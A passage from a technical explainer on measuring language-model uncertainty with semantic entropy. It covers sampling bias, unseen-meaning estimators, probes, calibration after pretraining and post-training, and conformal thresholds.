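The outlier has a low value in the first three rows and a high value in the last two. Melbourne is the outlier on all five scores, but graded similarity can change the result. If the model scores the similarity of Melbourne and Canberra at 0.5, Melbourne's degree confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.4 because each of the six Canberra answers counts as half a match. Sydney, still at 0.3, then looks like the outlier.

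A score for each answer also lets the system choose which one to show. Wang and colleagues noted that self-consistency could extend to open-ended text if there were a good measure of agreement between answers. One way to do this is to choose the answer with the highest degree, which gives the same result as a majority vote when similarity is all-or-nothing. SelfCheckGPT applies a similar comparison to each sentence of a long answer. However, an answer that disagrees with the rest can still be right. If the model had named Sydney six times and Canberra once, the share of matching answers would rank Canberra, the right answer, last.

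## How many answers to sample and how to reduce the cost

Most of the experiments described so far used ten sampled answers per question. Sampling fewer would take less compute, but a small sample can miss meanings that the model gives only occasionally, which makes the model look more certain than it is. Better statistical methods can recover some of the lost information. A system with access to the model's internal activations can avoid sampling, though it usually detects fewer errors than sampling does.

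### What a small sample misses

If a model gives one meaning 80% of the time and another 20%, the true semantic entropy is 0.50. Five sampled answers will all have the same meaning in 33% of cases ($0.8^5 + 0.2^5$), and the discrete semantic entropy computed from them is then zero.

| Sampled answers | Chance that all agree | Average discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.44 |
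| 20 | 1% | 0.47 |

The average is too low at every sample size because errors in the two directions don't cancel. Among five answers, the rarer meaning should appear once. If it doesn't appear, the estimate falls by 0.50, but if it appears twice, the estimate rises by only 0.17. Statisticians call this kind of estimate a plug-in estimate because it puts the observed shares into the entropy formula as if they were the true probabilities. With $K$ possible meanings and $n$ answers, it is too low by roughly $(K-1)/2n$ on average when $n$ is large compared with $K$. The Monte Carlo estimate of predictive entropy avoids this bias because it uses the model's own probability for each string.

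Entropy estimated from a few answers is too low on average, and the shortfall grows with the number of possible meanings. With 20 equally likely meanings the true entropy is 3.00, and with 1,000 it is 6.91, but estimates from ten answers average 2.01 and 2.30. The bias therefore shrinks the differences between very uncertain questions, which can change the AUROC, whereas a bias that was the same for every question would not. The equivalence judge can cause the opposite error, because wrongly separating answers that mean the same thing raises the estimated entropy. A score can therefore look about right because the two errors offset each other.

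### Estimating the meanings that did not appear

Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch a few hundred butterflies and want to know how many species they missed. The Good–Turing method uses the number of species caught exactly once. For sampled answers, let $f_1$ be the number of meanings that appear once. The estimated probability that the next answer will have a new meaning is

$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

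To see why, suppose we set aside each of the ten answers in turn and check whether its meaning appears among the other nine. It is new only if that meaning appeared once in the full sample, so the fraction of answers that would have been new is $f_1/n$. In the Australian example, where ten answers split 6-3-1, only Melbourne appears once, so the estimated missing probability is 0.1. If ten answers split 4-2-1-1-1-1, it is 0.4.

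*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* applies this idea to language models. The semantic alphabet size is the number of distinct meanings a model could give in reply to a question. If $k$ meanings appear in the sample, the Good–Turing estimate of the total is

$$\frac{k\,n}{n - f_1}.$$

This gives 3.3 meanings for the 6-3-1 split and 10 for the 4-2-1-1-1-1 split. The conversion assumes that the sample covers the same share of the meanings as it does of the probability, which is true only if all meanings are equally likely. When there are many rare meanings, the true number is likely to be higher.

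The formula also fails in two cases. If all ten answers differ, it divides by zero. If no meaning appears exactly once, it returns the number observed, so when five answers agree by luck, it misses any other meanings the model could have given. The paper's hybrid estimator therefore takes the larger of the Good–Turing estimate and the eigenvalue score, the graded count of meanings from the previous section. If all the answers differ, it uses the eigenvalue score alone.

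An estimate of the unseen meanings can also correct the entropy. The Chao–Shen estimator, another method from ecology, first shrinks each observed share to leave some probability for unseen meanings. It then divides each term of the entropy by the probability that a meaning with that share would appear in the sample, so that a rare meaning also counts for similarly rare ones that did not appear. For the 6-3-1 split, the shares shrink to 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06. The paper's version uses the hybrid estimate to set how much the shares shrink.

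The researchers tested these estimators on five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. Since nobody knows the true semantic entropy, they used a probability-weighted estimate from 100 answers as the reference, and measured how far the estimates from ten answers were from it. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over the models:

| Question set | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
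|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about passages) | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO (questions with many right answers) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The hybrid had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set, but it can overshoot. For three POTATO questions, the first ten answers happened to include a meaning that was very rare among all 100, so the estimator allowed for many more unseen meanings.

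More accurate entropy estimates did not reliably improve error detection. The researchers ranked 11 scores by how often each had a higher AUROC than the others, and gave each rank as a range to reflect statistical uncertainty. The hybrid entropy ranked fourth or fifth, ahead of ordinary semantic entropy, which ranked between seventh and eleventh. Chao–Shen fell in the same range as ordinary semantic entropy, even though it cut the squared error on BioASQ by 40%. The eigenvalue score and kernel language entropy both ranked between first and third, although neither corrects for unseen meanings. The hybrid's advantage may therefore come more from graded similarity than from its correction for unseen meanings.

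### Getting more from two to five answers

The standard 2024 formula for semantic entropy rescales the cluster totals to sum to 1, which discards useful information about how much probability the sample missed. In the Australian example, the strings that didn't appear in the sample have a total probability of 0.40.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use it in a Bayesian estimator. Instead of computing one entropy from the observed shares, the method considers every possible set of probabilities for the meanings and gives more weight to those that fit the sample. Its starting assumption is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of assigning weights to sets of probabilities that add up to one. Each observed answer then shifts the weight. If there are $K$ possible meanings and meaning $j$ appears $c_j$ times, the updated distribution is

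$$\text{Dirichlet}(\alpha + c_1, \dots, \alpha + c_K),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the starting assumption. The estimate is the average entropy under this distribution.

Suppose there are two possible meanings, $\alpha$ is 1, and all five answers agree. The plug-in estimate is 0, but the Bayesian estimate is 0.35, because five matching answers would still be fairly likely if the second meaning had a probability of 10% or 20%.

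The sequence probabilities then narrow the range. A meaning's probability must be at least the total probability of the distinct sampled strings that express it, so Canberra must have a probability of at least 0.42, Sydney 0.15 and Melbourne 0.03. The method discards any set of probabilities that breaks these limits. Even a single answer is therefore informative. If there are only two possible meanings, the entropy cannot exceed 0.10 when the answer's string has a probability of 0.98, but it could be anything up to 0.69 when that probability is 0.25.

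In practice the number of possible meanings, $K$, is unknown, so the method averages over several values of $K$, weighting each by how often it occurred in a separate set of training questions. This requires many sampled answers to the training questions but no correctness labels.

The experiments covered three models, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to a 24-billion-parameter Mistral, and four question sets. Ciosek and colleagues used 200 questions from each set for training and 800 for testing. These are the average AUROCs over the 12 combinations:

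| Sampled answers | Discrete semantic entropy | 2024 formula, length-normalised | Bayesian estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.677 | 0.685 | 0.749 |
| 5 | 0.765 | 0.765 | 0.781 |

The gain is large with two answers but shrinks to a small one with five. With two answers, discrete semantic entropy can only be 0 if they match or 0.69 if they don't, so many questions tie. Sequence probabilities break those ties, and Ciosek and colleagues say using them was key to the good results. A user who sees only the text, without these probabilities, would therefore probably gain much less.

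The method can also adapt the number of answers to each question. It computes the variance of the entropy under the updated distribution, which measures how uncertain the estimate still is, and keeps sampling until the variance is low enough. Hard questions therefore get more samples than easy ones. With this rule, the estimator reached the same AUROC as the standard method with 59% as many samples on average, or about six answers instead of ten.

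### Choosing the temperature

Temperature also determines how often a small sample contains a second meaning. Suppose the two answers in the 80–20 example are single tokens:

| Temperature | Probabilities | Chance that five answers agree | True entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 and 0.06 | 74% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 33% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 14% | 0.64 |

Raising the temperature makes the second answer easier to find, but it also produces answers the model would otherwise hardly ever give. Almost every question gets an uncertainty score of zero at a temperature near zero, and ten different nonsensical answers at a very high one. The score can't separate right answers from wrong ones at either extreme, so the best temperature must lie between them.

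Kuhn and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.5 worked best for OPT, a model without instruction tuning, on TriviaQA. At higher temperatures, the sampled answers shared fewer words but were also correct less often. They point out that earlier work tested predictive entropy at a temperature of 1, which probably made the measure look worse than it was.

Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and report that their method was not particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. They restricted each draw to the 50 most probable tokens, and to the smallest set of tokens with a combined probability of at least 0.9. These limits remove many of the unlikely tokens that make high temperatures risky. They separately generated the answer to be judged, at a temperature of 0.1, so more variety in the samples did not make that answer less accurate.

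The type of model may also explain the difference. Farquhar and colleagues used chat and instruction-tuned models. Post-training often concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, so a higher temperature may be needed to sample the others. Each paper tested only one type of model, so we can't tell from their results whether this is the reason. A temperature of 1 is a reasonable default for a chat model, but it helps to test a few values on questions with known answers.

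### Steering towards other meanings

Random sampling mostly produces repeats. If a model answers "Canberra" 95% of the time, ten sampled answers will all be "Canberra" in about 60% of cases. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues proposed semantically diverse language generation (SDLG), which searches directly for alternative answers.

The method starts from one complete answer, such as "The capital is Canberra". An NLI model helps find the word whose replacement would change the meaning most, and the language model's own probabilities show which replacements are plausible. The method swaps in a replacement, such as "Sydney", deletes everything after it, and has the language model finish the sentence. It then repeats this with other replacements.

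The resulting answers are deliberately unrepresentative, so counting them would exaggerate the uncertainty. Importance weighting corrects for this by weighting each answer by the probability that the model would produce it, divided by the probability that the steered procedure would. In the 80–20 example, suppose steering produces each meaning half the time. Each answer with the common meaning gets a weight of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each answer with the rare meaning gets 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If ten answers split 5-5, the total weights are 8 and 2, which matches the 80–20 split. The chance that five steered answers all agree is 6%, compared with 33% for ordinary sampling.

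The correction becomes unstable if steering seldom produces an answer that the model often gives, because that answer gets a very large weight whenever it appears. Weights also can't restore a meaning that steering never produces. The method needs token probabilities and control over how the model continues a text, which many commercial services don't provide.

### What ten answers cost

Sampling ten answers roughly multiplies the cost of generation by ten, but the exact increase depends on the lengths of the question and answer. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, express the cost of sampling $S$ answers as

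$$S \times (T_{\text{question}} + T_{\text{answer}}) \times C,$$

where the $T$s are numbers of tokens and $C$ is the cost of running the model on one token. This assumes that the model reads the question again for every answer. Software can often process the question once and reuse the result, which changes the total a great deal. The table compares one answer with eleven, the ten samples plus a separate answer for the user:

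| Task | Question tokens | Answer tokens | Total for one answer | Total for eleven, question read once | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 40 | 20 | 60 | 260 | 4.3 times |
| Question about a long document | 5,000 | 20 | 5,020 | 5,220 | 1.04 times |
| Problem with long reasoning | 40 | 2,000 | 2,040 | 22,040 | 10.8 times |

Sampling therefore adds very little to the cost when the answers are short and the document is long, and it adds the most when the model writes out long reasoning. Token counts are only a rough guide, because writing a token usually takes more time than reading one. But a server can generate the ten answers in parallel, so the user's wait may grow much less than the cost.

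Comparing the answers takes additional computation. Ten answers need between 9 and 45 comparisons, each in both directions. An NLI judge such as DeBERTa, with only about 1.5 billion parameters, adds little computation, but a language model used as the judge can add far more. If the ten Australian answers arrive in order of frequency, the algorithm makes 12 comparisons and calls the judge 24 times. With 100 tokens per prompt, the judge reads 2,400 tokens, far more than the 260 in the first row of the table. For short answers, the choice of judge can therefore affect the total computation more than the number of samples does.

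### Predicting semantic entropy without sampling

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a question would have high or low semantic entropy. The probes take as input the model's hidden states, which are the vectors it computes internally as it processes text, so sampling is needed only during training.

For each training question, the model generated one greedy answer, and a hidden state was saved. The model then generated ten answers at temperature 1, from which the discrete semantic entropy was computed. A threshold split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and was chosen to make the scores within each group as close together as possible. A logistic regression, which is a simple linear classifier, was then trained to predict a question's group from the hidden state. The training doesn't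 require known correct answers, so any collection of questions will do.

The probes predicted the high and low groups with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model, layer and question set. They were only slightly worse when they used the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Some of the highest scores are less impressive because BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions. These tend to have low entropy because they have few possible answers, so a probe can do well on BioASQ just by recognising the type of question.

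A further test gives better evidence that the probes respond to uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues added passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, even though the probe's training data included no such passages.

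The natural alternative is an accuracy probe, trained on labels that mark each answer right or wrong. On new questions from the training datasets, the two kinds of probe detected wrong answers about equally well. On datasets not used in training, the semantic entropy probes did better for every model, by 0.02 to 0.11 in average AUROC. Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to predict from a model's hidden states because it is a property of the model itself, while an accuracy probe may learn which topics are hard in one dataset.

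The probes did not match sampling on unfamiliar datasets. Against that, they avoid what Kossen and colleagues put at a five- to tenfold increase in computing cost. They also inherit the blind spot of the score they imitate, because a question that produces a consistent error has low semantic entropy in the training data. (Whether hidden states hold information about errors that samples miss is a separate question.)

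### Predicting the whole distribution

Phillips and colleagues train a small network to predict the distribution of answers instead of a single score, a method they call semantic self-distillation. For each of 4,000 training questions, they sample 32 answers from the language model at temperature 1, turn each answer into a vector with an embedding model, and compress the vector to 16 numbers. The small network, called the student, receives the language model's hidden state at the end of the question and predicts where the answer vectors will lie, as a mixture of up to ten Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions.

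The uncertainty score is the Rényi entropy of order 2, which is low when the predicted answers are close together. Phillips and colleagues chose this order because it has an exact formula for Gaussian mixtures, so the system needs no samples at run time. The student has 0.6 million to 10 million parameters, compared with 3 billion to 8 billion in the language models they tested.

They compared the method with semantic entropy and both kinds of probe on seven models. The second question set was a part of the MMLU exam that makes sense without the multiple-choice options. These are the average AUROCs for detecting wrong answers:

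| Method | What it needs in training | Answers sampled at run time | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Nothing | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Sampled answers and an equivalence judge | None | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Accuracy probe | Labels for correctness | None | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Semantic self-distillation | Sampled answers and an embedding model | None | 0.708 | 0.623 |

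Avoiding sampling lowered AUROC by 0.03 to 0.10 on TriviaQA. On MMLU, the accuracy probe beat semantic entropy, so sampling had no advantage there if labels were available. Self-distillation came last on both sets, but it transferred fairly well. When Phillips and colleagues trained students for three of the models on one question set and tested them on the other, the average AUROC was only 0.04 to 0.05 lower than for students trained on the same kind of question as the test set.

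Part of the weakness comes from compressing the answers. On TriviaQA, the spread of the 32 sampled vectors had an average AUROC of 0.699 when each answer was compressed to 16 numbers and 0.757 with 128. The student still did best with 16, because the larger vectors were too hard to learn from 4,000 questions. It also learned some models much better than others, and detected errors better where its predictions followed the sampled spread more closely. Phillips and colleagues therefore advise checking how closely they match on held-out questions before relying on the score.

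The student's predicted distribution can also be used to assess a particular answer. The student was very good at detecting answers that belonged to a different question, with AUROCs above 0.94 in 12 of 14 tests, but poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.62. This is probably because a wrong answer of the right type, such as another city, lies close to the right answer in the embedding space.

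How much computation a student saves depends on how many questions the system will answer. Training one student takes 128,000 sampled answers, as many as scoring 12,800 questions with ten samples each. A busy service would soon save more samples than that, and Phillips and colleagues note that reinforcement learning already produces many answers to each training question, which developers could reuse. For a few hundred important questions, sampling takes less computation and usually detects errors better. A system could also use a probe on every question and sample only when the probe's prediction is close to the threshold.

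## When agreement among answers matches the rate of correct ones

Sampling doesn't check facts, so answers that a model gives in 90% of its samples could be right only 20% of the time. Yet for some models, vote share closely matches accuracy, so about 70% of the answers with a 70% vote share are right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that this match is a by-product of pretraining, and they use that argument to predict when it should fail.

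### Treating the model as a classifier

Nakkiran and colleagues collapse every possible answer to its meaning, so the language model acts as a classifier whose classes are meanings. Its prediction is the most probable meaning, and its confidence is that meaning's probability, $v$, which the vote share estimates. The model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if, for every value $c$,

$$\Pr(\text{top meaning is right} \mid v = c) = c.$$

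The definition applies to the most common meaning, not to a separate answer that the user might see. It also doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among other meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect every meaning's probability to be calibrated, because the model would have to learn far too many separate corrections during training. The theory therefore supports vote share more directly than semantic entropy, which also depends on the smaller clusters.

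### How a miscalibrated model could lower its loss

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to its training text. Suppose that on some group of questions a model gives its top meaning a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. It could scale down every string that has the top meaning and scale up all the others, until the top meaning has a probability of 0.6. The part of the loss that depends on whether the top meaning is right would then fall:

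$$\text{before: } -0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696$$
$$\text{after: } -0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 = 0.673$$

The loss falls by 0.023 nats per question. The rest of the loss doesn't change, because the strings within each group keep their relative probabilities. The reduction shrinks quickly as the model gets closer to calibration. If the model were right 65% of the time, the reduction would be only 0.006 nats, so training does little to correct small calibration errors.

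A language model can't rescale whole answers directly, because it writes one token at a time. To make a Canberra answer less likely, it has to start with the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the correction multiplies each candidate token's probability by

$$1 + (e^{\tau(v)} - 1)\,g$$

and then rescales the results to sum to one. Here $g$ is the chance that the answer will have the top meaning if the model writes that token, and $\tau(v)$ sets the size of the correction for questions with confidence $v$. Moving from 0.7 to 0.6 requires $e^{\tau} = 0.64$. With invented probabilities for the question about Australia's capital, the first step looks like this:

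| First token | Original probability | Chance of a Canberra answer | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.35 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| It | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Sydney | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The probability of "It" stays the same because the word leaves the choice of city open. Answers that begin with "It" are corrected when the model names the city, by lowering the probability of Canberra at that point from 0.7 to 0.6. The new total for Canberra is 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.60, as intended.

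The first step already depends on $v$, since a question with a confidence of 0.9 may need a different correction from one with 0.7. The model must therefore be able to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, though it doesn't have to predict which answer is right.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no correction of this kind lowers its loss, and that a small circuit can carry out the correction if it receives $v$ and $g$. They conjecture the rest of the argument, assuming that a model learns every easily learned improvement during pretraining, which an earlier theorem supports only in part, and that a correction is easy to learn if a small circuit can compute it. The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the training data, so they would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA,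 whose questions invite popular misconceptions.

### What the experiments found

The experiments consisted of more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two maths datasets (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). The models answered in a short phrase, in a full sentence or, for maths only, after writing out their reasoning (chain-of-thought). Each prompt included five example questions with answers, and each model gave 50 answers per question at temperature 1.

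Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning, whether in phrases or sentences. Size made little difference. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, meaning their vote shares were low where their accuracy was low. By contrast, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size.

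Instruction-tuned models and models that reasoned first were often miscalibrated. The table shows the calibration error, a smoothed average of the gap between confidence and accuracy, for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2:

| Version and answer style | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
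| Base, reasoning | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Tuned, phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Tuned, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Tuned, reasoning | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.94 is possible only if a model nearly always repeats one answer and that answer is nearly always wrong. An error this large may partly reflect how the software extracted the short answers, so that row should carry less weight than the others.

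In another test of the proposed mechanism, Nakkiran and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights, called a LoRA adapter, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models. They trained the adapter to give, immediately after the question, the final answer the model would have reached, right or wrong. Where the adapter closely matched the model's own distribution of answers, the model was also well calibrated. This check is useful in practice because it needs no answer key. It is less decisive as evidence for the mechanism, because there were only 15 combinations of model and answer style, and most of the poor matches came from runs with reasoning, so some other effect of reasoning could produce the same pattern.

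### Why post-training and reasoning break calibration

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers rather than for matching the frequencies of answers in text. Suppose that, on a group of questions, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B is right the other 30%. A calibrated model that gives A 70% of the time and B 30% gets an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A model that always gives A gets 0.70. Training therefore pushes A's share of the sampled answers towards 1 while A is still right only 70% of the time, which makes the model overconfident.

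Results from three versions of Mistral 7B support this explanation. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss as pretraining, were better calibrated than a version that was also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair, and it left that version significantly miscalibrated. The problem therefore seems to come from the training objective rather than from instruction tuning itself.

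Reasoning has the opposite effect and makes base models underconfident. A model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it, so the condition for calibration fails. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest lead. For example, if 60% of the samples reach the right answer and the rest give many different wrong ones, the vote share is 0.6 but the majority answer is right nearly every time. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2, perhaps because the two effects work against each other.

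Many of the models people now use have had reinforcement learning and reason before they answer, so in practice vote share can seldom be read as a probability. It may still give a useful ranking, but its values need correcting.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that models tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback looked miscalibrated, but that a single temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several evaluations. This correction works if tuning has sharpened every distribution in the same way. For example, if tuning squares the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and rescales them to sum to 1, they become 0.84 and 0.16, and a temperature of 2 restores the originals. The correction is less exact for longer answers, because temperature acts on every token, including those that affect only the wording. It also can't restore the right order if tuning has made a wrong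 answer more probable than the right one.

### Rewarding agreement only when the answer is right

Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers usually gives a right answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Eight identical wrong answers earn the same as eight different ones, so a model can settle on a single wrong answer without penalty. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) change the reward in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*. Their method, CSR, samples eight answers to each training question and gives answer $j$ the reward

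$$r_j = Q_j + \lambda\,\big[Q_j a_j + (1-Q_j)(1-a_j)\big],$$

where $Q_j$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $a_j$ is the fraction of the other seven answers that match it. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

Suppose four of the eight answers are right, three give the same wrong answer, and one gives a different wrong answer. With $\lambda = 1$, each right answer scores 1.43, each of the three matching wrong answers scores 0.71, and the other wrong answer scores 1. Training therefore favours right answers most and discourages agreement among wrong answers.

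The agreement term does not work when used alone, because it rewards eight different wrong answers as much as eight matching right ones. When Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model with only this term, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3%.

They trained three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, then tested them on that set and three others. As a confidence score they used $e^{-SE}$, where $SE$ is the discrete semantic entropy of 16 answers. The table gives averages over the four sets:

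| Model and training | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, before training | 0.173 | 0.747 |
| Llama 3.1, reward for correctness only | 0.186 | 0.767 |
| Llama 3.1, CSR | 0.108 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5, before training | 0.259 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5, reward for correctness only | 0.258 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5, CSR | 0.111 | 0.868 |
| Mistral, before training | 0.201 | 0.743 |
| Mistral, reward for correctness only | 0.206 | 0.748 |
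| Mistral, CSR | 0.130 | 0.805 |

Rewarding correctness alone made little difference to either measure, so CSR's gains don't simply come from better answers. CSR gave up some accuracy compared with the ordinary reward. On HotpotQA, it raised Llama's accuracy from 18.8% to 27.0%, while the ordinary reward raised it to 30.8%. CSR also reduced the number of samples needed. On HotpotQA, the CSR-trained Llama model had a higher AUROC with 8 answers than the original model had with 32.

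The calibration errors are not comparable with those of Nakkiran and colleagues, because $e^{-SE}$ is usually lower than the vote share. For a 6-3-1 split, $e^{-SE}$ is 0.41 and the vote share is 0.6. There is no theoretical reason for $e^{-SE}$ to equal accuracy. The AUROC gains are stronger evidence, since they don't depend on how the entropy is converted into a confidence.

### Asking the same question in other words

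Sampling repeatedly from one prompt measures how a model responds to that wording. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, instead divided a fixed number of samples among paraphrases of the question. They scored uncertainty by how widely the answers' vectors were spread. These are the AUROCs for Llama 2 7B with 12 answers per question:

| Source of the 12 answers | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
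|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| Six wordings, two answers each | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

AUROC measures ranking, although Cox and colleagues describe the gain from paraphrasing as an improvement in calibration. Paraphrasing helped the chat model but did almost nothing for the base model, probably because a chat model can give one answer almost every time to one wording and a different answer to another. Repeating a single prompt can miss this disagreement. In tests with GPT-3.5, paraphrasing raised AUROC without lowering accuracy, whereas gains from changing the temperature came with a loss of accuracy.

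They also measured how much of the total spread came from differences between wordings. With two wordings of each TriviaQA question and six answers to each, the share was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model. Random sampling alone would produce about 17%, so wording affected both models substantially, and the chat model more.

Grouping answers by meaning removes one effect of rewording, but the resulting score is not the probability that the answer is right. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example. One prompt yields "urgent review" with probability 0.45 and "immediate escalation" with 0.15, while a reworded prompt yields 0.20 and 0.40. The total for urgent care is 0.60 both times. A conversion learned from cases not used to build the score might turn that 0.60 into a 0.51 probability that the case is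 urgent. In Dixon's experiments, the converted probabilities were largely stable under paraphrase but still depended on the order of the evidence.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses held-out questions with known answers to set a threshold, and its guarantee holds even if the score is badly calibrated. Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026) apply it in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*. They collect the uncertainty scores of the held-out questions that the model answered correctly, then accept a new answer if its score is no higher than the $1-\alpha$ quantile of those scores, for a user-chosen $\alpha$.

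Suppose the model answered 99 held-out questions correctly and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The threshold is the 90th lowest of the 99 scores. If the model also answers a new question correctly, that question's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the system accepts the answer.

The system is guaranteed to accept at least 90% of right answers. This guarantee doesn't limit how many accepted answers are wrong, although Karimi and colleagues describe it that way in their abstract. If a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and the score is random, the system accepts about 450 right answers and 450 wrong ones, so half of the accepted answers are wrong even though the guarantee holds.

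Someone who mainly wants to avoid errors can apply the same argument to wrong answers. With 99 wrong held-out answers, a threshold just below their tenth-lowest score lets through at most 10% of new wrong answers on average. The error rate among accepted answers still depends on how often the model is wrong overall.

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the held-out and new questions could swap places without changing their joint distribution. Setting the threshold on trivia and using it for medical questions breaks this assumption, and updating the model can break it too. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the system could accept nearly all correct answers about history but far fewer about chemistry.

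Karimi and colleagues use a variant of semantic entropy that clusters the embeddings of ten answers. Each answer belongs partly to every cluster, and the method rescales the entropy to a score $u$ between 0 and 1. The method then raises the score if the clusters look unreliable, for instance because the largest one is small or loosely packed:

$$\hat u = \frac{\lambda u}{1 + (\lambda - 1)u}, \qquad 1 \le \lambda \le 2.$$

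In their example, nine of ten answers name Sydney as Australia's capital. The score is 0.55, just below a threshold of 0.58, but the adjustment raises it to 0.62 and the system abstains. If all ten answers fell in a single Sydney cluster, $u$ and $\hat u$ would both be 0 whatever the value of $\lambda$, so the adjustment can't catch an error that every answer repeats.

On TriviaQA, the adjusted score had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the unadjusted one. Karimi and colleagues report these results for the threshold:

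| $\alpha$ | Right answers accepted | All answers accepted | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.1% | 55.4% | 4.4% |
| 0.10 | 92.3% | 75.8% | 8.8% |
| 0.20 | 83.5% | 89.4% | 17.8% |

The share of right answers accepted meets the guarantee in every row, but the other figures are hard to reconcile with the method. A larger $\alpha$ lowers the threshold, so the system should accept fewer answers, but in these rows it accepts more. The model's implied accuracy also rises from about 55% at the smallest $\alpha$ to 88% at the largest, although $\alpha$ has no effect on the answers. The low error rates are therefore weak evidence that the method controls errors.

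The correctness labels are another weakness. Karimi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its embedding was close enough to that of the reference answer, but general-purpose embeddings often place contradictory answers close together. A conformal guarantee applies only to correctness as defined by the labeling method.

The same approach can return a set of answers instead of a decision to accept or abstain. The system scores each sampled answer by combining the question's uncertainty with how well the answer fits a large cluster, and keeps the answers that score below a threshold. A right answer among the samples then has at least a $1-\alpha$ chance of staying in the set. At $\alpha = 0.10$, the sets kept 93.9% of the right answers. If none of the sampled answers is right, the set can't contain a right answer at any threshold.

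## Consistent errors and ambiguous questions

No score that uses only the distribution of sampled answers can distinguish a model that gives the same wrong answer every time from one that is always right. A question with several acceptable answers can also produce the same spread as a question whose answer the model hasn't learned, and no such score can then separate the two.

### Two questions with the same distribution

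Suppose a model gives three answers to each of these questions, each with probability one third:

| Question | Answers | Semantic entropy | Vote share | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is one essential component of the fire triangle? | Heat, fuel, oxygen | 1.10 | 0.33 | All |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | 1.10 | 0.33 | One third |

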